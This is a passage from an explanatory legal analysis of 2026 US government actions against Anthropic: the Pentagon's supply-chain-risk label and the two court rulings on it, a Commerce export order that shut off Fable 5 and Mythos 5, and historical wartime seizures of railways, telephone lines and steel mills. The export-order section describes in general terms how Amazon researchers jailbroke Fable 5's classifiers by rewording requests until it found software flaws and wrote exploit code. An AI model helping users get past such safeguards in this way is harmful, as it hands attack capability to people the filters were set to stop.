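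Officials also had a practical worry. Michael stated in court papers that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction, which a commander would understandably dislike. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, makes a more general objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on it.

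Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it had already given up every restriction except two. Suppliers ordinarily state what their products are unfit for, and the customer can go elsewhere. The word "lawful" also protects less than it appears to, because government lawyers decide first what is lawful, and Congress has written no substantive rules for military AI. Rozenshtein blames Congress for the whole dispute. He thinks that if it had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military and the threat would never have arisen.

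The disagreement depends partly on how easily the Pentagon could replace Claude. If it could switch in a week, Anthropic's conditions amounted to declining a sale, but if switching took six months and a war began in the meantime, the conditions would apply to real operations. Hegseth allowed six months, and the military reportedly went on using Claude in the war with Iran, which suggests dependence. Still, the usual remedy for depending on one supplier is to sign up a second, and Hegseth himself had told Amodei he had many suppliers to choose from.

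### A risk and a necessity

Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other. The supply chain label means the military should remove a product, while an order under the act would mean the military needs the product so badly that the government must compel its supply.

The Pentagon could consistently see Claude as essential and Anthropic as a risk if it feared that the company would openly withhold something. A hospital with only one oxygen supplier would likewise worry about a clause that lets the supplier cut it off, because it needs the oxygen. The argument doesn't work if the Pentagon feared sabotage, and the four-page memo from Michael that justified the label relied heavily on that fear. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. If officials believed that, ordering the company to build them a new model would have been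 a serious mistake, because the company could sabotage that model too.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes. Each has its own route through the courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
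| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | Anyone able to manipulate the product, on the majority's reading |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, other manipulation |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Neither statute requires a declared emergency. The closest equivalent was the government's claim under section 4713 that the matter was urgent, which it used to justify acting before Anthropic could respond.

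On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco blocked the government's actions. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

Lin's main reason was free speech. The government may not punish a company for criticising it, so the case depended on motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised its risk level. Lin also noted that nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, although the same restrictions had been in force for two years.

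Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply, because a reply would have corrected a basic mistake. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim about sabotage during an operation. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws, a risk Lin thought applied to any AI supplier.

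Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts by enemies, not open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any. The government conceded that no law supported his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin rejected outright only the claim that the president had exceeded his own authority.

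The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company and was unwilling to supervise how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

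The D.C. Circuit's September decision, written by Judge Gregory Katsas, depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". The majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling something, whether or not the motive is bad. It therefore asked "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling. On that reading, a supplier that can shape how a model behaves, and uses that ability to enforce its own limits, can be a risk however sincere it is. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and make a military operation fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

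Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, describes the rest of the reasoning. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. It excused the lack of notice because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It agreed that Anthropic's statements were protected speech, but found "no causal connection" between them and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

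The record gives some support to both courts' views of motive. Hegseth announced the penalty on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it depend on the contract terms. That fits the appeals court's view, because Anthropic could apparently have avoided the label by signing and still criticised him freely. But Amodei had already been writing and giving interviews about these issues for weeks, and Michael's memo treats the publicity as a separate reason. The government also told Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, which is hard to reconcile with a label that Anthropic could have avoided by signing. Lin's account of the record seems better overall, particularly for Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, which had no connection to a failed contract. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower label.

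Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, which she read as a law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk by being willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The text is ambiguous. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, which supports the majority, but "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage", which suggests that it means something similar. The practical consequences favour Henderson's reading. The law firm asks whether a cloud provider that says it will cut off service over unpaid bills is now a supply chain risk, and it isn't obvious why it wouldn't be.

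The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its covered systems. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop if told to. Much of the damage to Anthropic therefore remains, even though it lost only one of the two cases.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic's supporters included the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit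 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither side has changed its position. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it wouldn't allow uses such as weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

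### Why an unused threat can work

None of these judges ruled on whether the Defense Production Act lets the government rewrite an AI company's terms, because the Pentagon never issued an order under the act for them to review. Once it chose to exclude Anthropic, it had no reason to issue one. In her ruling, Lin mentioned the act only as evidence, citing Hegseth's threat to use it as a sign that he didn't really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

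A threat like this can work even if the government never issues an order, because a company has to decide before it knows what the law is. Suppose giving in would cost a company $200 million in lost customers and departing staff. It thinks refusing carries a 30% chance of an order that would cause $1 billion of disruption before a court could rule. The expected cost of refusing is $300 million, so it gives in, even though the order would probably never have come. A strong legal case helps the company only if a judge acts before the damage is done.

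The government has its own reasons not to carry out the threat. If it issued an order and lost in court, every AI company would learn that the power didn't exist. While the question stays open, officials can use the threat in any negotiation. Rozenshtein suspected in February that the uncertainty might be the government's aim.

Anthropic refused the ultimatum within two days. It is harder to tell whether the threat influenced other developers. By the time of the ultimatum, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, but they may have just wanted the contracts. The supply chain label probably matters more to them now. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes US companies to punishment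 for refusing Pentagon demands. A developer that receives the same ultimatum next year can look up what happened to Anthropic when it refused, but will find no ruling on whether the government could have carried out the other half of the threat.

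## The June 2026 order that shut off two Anthropic models

The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to order the company to stop offering its two newest models to foreigners. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same evening. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

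### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters to stop it helping hackers, while Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went only to vetted partners (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The partners were using it to find and fix flaws in important software.

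Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026).

The two sides describe the next day differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

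The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the export rules, a foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's staff.

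Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company can estimate a request's location, but that doesn't distinguish a Canadian engineer working in Seattle from an American one. Many requests also arrive through other companies' software, so Anthropic may not know who typed them. Because the order took effect immediately, the company cut off all users. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

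The shut-off was worldwide partly because Anthropic did not check its customers' passports. A developer that did could have obeyed the same order and kept serving Americans. In that case, the order would not have kept the models from American criminals. The order also worked quickly because the models ran on computers that Anthropic used to serve its customers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection for software that people download, but outsiders could not run Fable 5 without Anthropic, so the company was the chokepoint.

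### How serious the jailbreak was

Lutnick's letter didn't describe the threat. The government's case came mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who posted that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. He said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order. He also said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

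Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company did not think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

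Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

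Fable 5's safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. For example, a classifier might block a request to look for bugs in accounting software because an attacker might ask the same thing. A user who rewords the request and gets an answer has jailbroken the model, but may have learned only what a competent programmer would have found. Anthropic said Amazon's result was a jailbreak of this kind. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, though it expected that someone eventually would.

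Anthropic had a stake in the results of its own tests, but it named the models, so other people can repeat the comparison. The government has published nothing similar. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the centre's job.

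The order has a better defence than the one officials gave. On the Friday afternoon they didn't have two weeks of test results. A technique that gets a minor answer past the filters might also get a dangerous one through, and by Sacks's account the company had refused to pause. That would justify a short suspension while somebody checked whether it could. It is a weaker argument for an open-ended worldwide ban, and it hardly explains why the ban covered Mythos 5, which had few filters to bypass and was already restricted to vetted partners.

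Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. Fortune reported that Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of approved partners. This suggests that officials did have a broader worry about hacking, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

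### The terms of the return

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

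Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in ordinary programming, which the company passes to an older model, Opus 4.8. The change therefore made Fable 5 slightly less useful in order to block something that, if Anthropic's tests are right, several other models would also have done.

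In his final letter, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols, standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would collaborate more closely with the government, including by giving government testers earlier access and computing capacity for their research. Some of this continued work it had been doing for nearly two years.

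Whether Anthropic had to make these promises to get its models back isn't public, but their place in the letter suggests that they at least helped. An order about two models thus ended with commitments, which no statute required, about models that didn't exist yet. When asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

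### The law behind the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

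Neither provision requires a declared emergency, and the president didn't declare one. The department used an "is-informed" letter, as it had to restrict Nvidia's chip exports in 2022. The letter binds the company as soon as it arrives, without public notice or a hearing. Officials can also give the notice orally and follow up in writing within two working days. They must find that the risk exists, but the regulation doesn't require them to show the company their evidence.

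Each provision fits the order badly in at least one respect. The regulation concerns the military-intelligence services of particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including civilians from allied countries. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the model's reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because an is-informed letter doesn't need the sign-off that a licence application does. That may be true under the regulation, but it doesn't clearly settle whether the statute required a review.

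The more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export at all. The order could be about three different things, and the legal case is much stronger for some than for others. The comparison below draws on Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

| What might count as the export | Who gets it | Fit with the export rules |
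|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Good, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular answers, such as working attack code | The user who asked | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Access to the running model | Anyone who can send a prompt | Weak, since the user never receives the technology |

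The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Under a 2016 rule, however, potential access alone doesn't count as a release. The department also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

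The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, since people can, with difficulty, work back from the version a computer runs to the source code, and the regulations still say that giving a foreigner in the United States the running version isn't an export. Distillation also takes many thousands of questions, so it could justify limits on heavy users more easily than a ban on a single prompt.

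Three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible but doubted that it covered ordinary use. The later law review essay is more sceptical, but the two agree on most of the substance. The department could probably have kept foreign engineers away from the weights, but the letter went much further.

An emergency power would have been an even worse fit. IEEPA exempts informational materials, and the 2019 emergency over foreign technology, which was still in force, was aimed mainly at imports from adversaries. The government probably got further with an ordinary licensing law than it would have by declaring an emergency.

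### Seventeen years of export controls by emergency

That licensing law is fairly new. From 2001 to 2018, the regulations that Lutnick used depended on an emergency declaration.

Congress passed the Export Administration Act in 1979 with an expiry date and repeatedly let it lapse while members argued over how strict export controls should be. The act lapsed in 1994, was briefly revived in late 2000 and expired again in August 2001. That month President George W. Bush issued Executive Order 13222. He found that, with the act expired, unrestricted foreign access to US goods and technology was an unusual and extraordinary threat. He declared a national emergency and used IEEPA to keep the existing regulations in force.

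The emergency was largely that Congress hadn't renewed a law. Exporters still filled in the same forms and applied to the same office. Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump renewed the emergency every August.

The arrangement had drawbacks, such as IEEPA's maximum civil fine, which was only about $11,000 per violation until Congress raised it in 2006 and again in 2007. But none was serious enough to force a decision. The Export Administration Act's expiry didn't force one either, because the president could fill the gap, and Congress put off the choice for 17 years. Congress could have voted to end the emergency, but that would have removed the legal basis for controlling most militarily useful exports, which hardly anyone wanted.

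Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, as part of the annual defence bill, and gave it no expiry date. Presidents kept renewing the 2001 emergency, partly because the new act left a few sanctions provisions of the old act in place.

In this way, an emergency can become routine without anyone seizing new powers. Congress ended export controls' reliance on emergency powers by making the controls permanent, so the commerce secretary no longer needs even a yearly notice from the president.

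### What courts and Congress could do

The 2018 act limits court review by exempting the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which people challenge federal agencies for acting arbitrarily or without explanation. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the department has plainly exceeded its powers, but the second argument is hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the place of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on an export blacklist. Such a challenger has to show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just that its reading of the law is unconvincing.

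This matters for whether access is an export. The government would probably lose if a judge simply had to choose the better reading, but it might well win if the judge could reject its reading only by finding it clearly forbidden, because no provision explicitly says that access to an AI model isn't an export.

One customer, the California legal software company Legion LegalTech, did sue. It employs Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after the models came back. Its lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

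Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within days of receiving its letters, but it didn't sue this time. It publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. That was probably sensible, since a lawsuit might have lasted longer than the shutdown and officials could restore the models whenever they liked. But when nobody sues, a short order like this can end without any court reviewing it. Courts sometimes decide a case after the dispute has ended if it is likely to recur, but someone has to keep pursuing the case.

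Congress could ask questions, hold hearings or change the statute. On 18 June the four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same abilities and who would decide when access could return. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

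### Blocking a model by a fair process

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took much the same position in a MeriTalk article. He thinks the government must be able to stop a model in extraordinary situations, but that this order didn't follow a consistent, rules-based process.

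The government's strongest defense is the need for speed. If Fable 5 really had been supplying cyber weapons, it might have kept doing so for weeks while outside assessors tested it and officials held a hearing. But that only justifies delaying the process until after the order. A statute could let officials suspend a model at once, then require them to give the developer written reasons, have the claim independently tested, and lift the suspension by a fixed date unless the tests supported it. Anthropic in effect got a hearing through two weeks of meetings with officials, but it had no right to those meetings, and there was no published standard for what it had to prove.

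Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that one-off letters may be the government's only option unless it is willing to consider broader safety rules. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal suggests that officials see the letters as the reason a developer would volunteer. OpenAI complied with the request about GPT-5.6 but said that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

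The department has since published a rule on remote access to chips. From 19 November 2026 exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule controls the shipment of the chips, so it doesn't depend on treating remote use as an export. It also formally removed the Biden administration's control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The published rules therefore contain fewer provisions on AI models than they did when Lutnick wrote his letter, and the department can still send another such letter.

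## Wartime takeovers in the United States and the steel seizure of 1952

The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 limited who could use the company's models but left Anthropic in charge of them. In the First World War the government went further and ran the country's railways and telephone lines before giving them back. In 1952 President Truman tried to take over most of the steel industry without a statute that authorised it, and the Supreme Court stopped him. These cases are the nearest American precedents for seizing a data centre or a model's weights.

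### The railways, 1917 to 1920

By late 1917 wartime traffic had overwhelmed the railways, and war materials sat waiting for trains. On 26 December President Wilson announced that the government was taking control of the railways and put his son-in-law, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, in charge, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. Wilson relied on a clause in an August 1916 army funding act that let the president take over transport systems in time of war. The country had been at war since April 1917, so that condition was clearly met.

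Railway people kept running the railways under McAdoo, who filled the supervisory posts with experienced managers and told them to stop putting their own companies first (Financial History, 2024).

Wilson took over the railways before anyone had settled what their owners would be paid. Congress (1918) addressed this in March with the Federal Control Act, which let the president guarantee each railway up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. A railway that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years would receive at most $10 million a year. If it was guaranteed the full amount and earned $14 million under government control, the government kept the extra $4 million. If it earned $6 million, the government made up the difference. An owner who thought the offer too low could accept up to 90% of the government's estimate and argue for the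 rest before a board of referees and then the Court of Claims.

The act also required the government to return each railway in "substantially as good repair" as it had found it, and to end its control within 21 months of the president's proclamation that the peace treaty was in force. The Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles, so the 21 months hadn't begun when the government returned the railways. Shortly after the war, McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of control because he thought private owners were unlikely to make the investments the railways needed (Sunday Magazine, *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*).

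In the *Transportation Act of 1920* (1920), Congress set 12.01 a.m. on 1 March 1920 as the end of federal control of the railroads, nearly 16 months after the armistice. The act left the 1916 power in place for future wars.

### The telephone and telegraph lines, 1918 to 1919

In July 1918 Congress passed a joint resolution that let the president take over any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system for the rest of the war if he thought it necessary for national security or defence. The resolution, which the Telephone Museum reproduces, required just compensation and tied the end of government control to the peace treaty. Wilson gave control of the lines to the Post Office under Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who took possession at the start of August.

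Burleson had long wanted the government to own the telephones. In December 1918, a few weeks after the armistice, he argued in his annual report that the war had proved him right. He also raised rates. The Purple Motes blog post *government takeover of all telephone systems* estimates that the increases raised the Bell System's local telephone revenue by about 14%. The government also compensated Bell for its losses under federal control, paying it $9.2 million, equal to 13% of the rest of its 1919 income.

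The companies therefore had little reason to sue, but South Dakota objected to the new local rates. In *Dakota Central* (1919), the Supreme Court held that the war power of Congress covered the takeover, including the rate-setting. It also held that courts could not review whether conditions had justified the takeover or whether officials had proper motives.

Rates had gone up and the public had turned against the takeover, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*. So Congress passed a resolution ordering the lines' return without waiting for the treaty, and the owners got them back on 1 August 1919.

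In a later case, *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Poston* (1921), a customer sued over a negligently delayed telegram. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable because the Postmaster General had been running its lines. An AI developer could make the same argument if the government seized its model and the model then harmed somebody. If it succeeded, the victim would need someone else to sue. Congress solved this problem for the railways in 1920 by requiring the president to name an agent whom people could sue instead of the railway companies.

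### The census in the Second World War

In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the commerce secretary give other agencies the answers to the 1940 census for use in the war. People had given those answers under a legal promise of confidentiality.

The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found in the archives that the Census Bureau began producing counts of Japanese Americans within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its staff then helped the Army plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast, using figures for areas as small as a city block. This work used counts, not names, and began before the new act passed, so the removal can't be blamed entirely on the act. But in 2007 Anderson and Seltzer published evidence that in August 1943 the bureau had also given the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of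 Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, which was lawful only because of the act.

The provision lapsed in 1947, which protected people who answered later censuses but not the 79 people whose details the Treasury already had.

### The steel mills, 1952

Late in 1951, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on a new contract. The union held off its strike while a federal wage board looked for a settlement. When that failed, the union announced a national strike for 12.01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

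Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the United States, and the order let the companies keep paying dividends. However, it also let Sawyer set wages, the subject of the dispute.

Truman could have turned to three statutes, and used none of them:

- The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him seek an order delaying the strike for 80 days. Congress had passed it over his veto and many people saw it as anti-union, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. Truman could also fairly say that the union had already waited 100 days.
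- The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the government place compulsory orders with a plant and seize the plant if it didn't fill them.
- The Defense Production Act still had its requisition power, since lapsed. Government lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

In 1947 Congress had also considered a general power to seize plants in labour disputes, but the House voted it down by more than three to one.

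The companies sued at once. Truman's lawyers argued that the president's roles as chief executive and commander in chief gave him inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe. A trial judge rejected this argument on 30 April, an appeals court suspended his ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May. On 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure, it ruled against Truman, six to three.

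In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court's majority that the president's power to seize the steel mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither supplied it. Seizing property to keep production going, he wrote, was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". The three dissenters thought the emergency justified the seizure. Truman returned the mills, and the strike he had tried to prevent lasted more than seven weeks.

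### Jackson's three categories

Five other justices agreed with the result but wrote their own opinions. Lawyers now rely most on the opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who had been President Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general and had himself defended a wartime factory seizure. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
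2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication. The president can then rely only on powers that Congress can't take away, and his power is "at its lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category of presidential power. The government admitted that no statute authorised the seizure, and he didn't think Congress had been silent, because it had already set out several other ways to deal with the problem.

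Black's opinion, read alone, would make almost any seizure without a statute illegal, but most of the justices who voted with him were less strict. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Justice William O. Douglas insisted that a seizure always needs specific authority. Justice Felix Frankfurter expressly left open whether a short seizure would be legal if it ended automatically unless Congress approved it. He also counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorised seizures, always with limits such as a fixed period or a defined emergency.

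Jackson was more suspicious of unwritten emergency powers. He thought the founders had suspected that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and he pointed out that Congress can grant large powers quickly when it wants to. The railway takeover supports his point about speed, since Congress passed a statute less than three months after Wilson took control.

### Section 606 and the networks

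Congress also put some wartime powers over communications into permanent law. Section 606 of the Communications Act (section 706 in the act's own numbering) gives the president three main powers, in the text of the U.S. Code:

- **Traffic.** During a war, he can order carriers to give priority to the communications he considers essential. A carrier that obeys is exempt from penalties for doing so.
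- **Radio stations and certain devices.** After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, he can close them or let a government department use them. The clause sets no end date.
- **Wire facilities.** After proclaiming a war or threat of war, he can do the same to these, for up to six months after the danger ends. Congress may set an earlier date by a resolution that doesn't need his signature, but the Supreme Court ruled against vetoes of that kind in 1983, so this check probably no longer works.

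Congress added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. Presidents seem to have used the radio power at least once, although the Institute for Law & AI writes that they have never used the radio and device power. The Code's notes to the section list an order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations, which Truman revoked in 1947. No president has applied the section to computers.

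The argument over whether section 606 of the Communications Act applies to the internet began in earnest in 2010, when senators were promoting a bill on emergency powers over cyberspace. Critics feared an internet "kill switch", and the sponsors replied that the president already had one. Their committee's report, quoted in Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013), interpreted section 606 as letting him take over wire communications and "shut a network down". Jessica Rosenworcel, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has warned that a president would need only a favourable opinion from his attorney general to shut down the internet, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. A bill from Representative Anna Eshoo would have limited the section to imminent and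 specific threats and required notice to congressional leaders within 12 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*. Congress hasn't added those limits.

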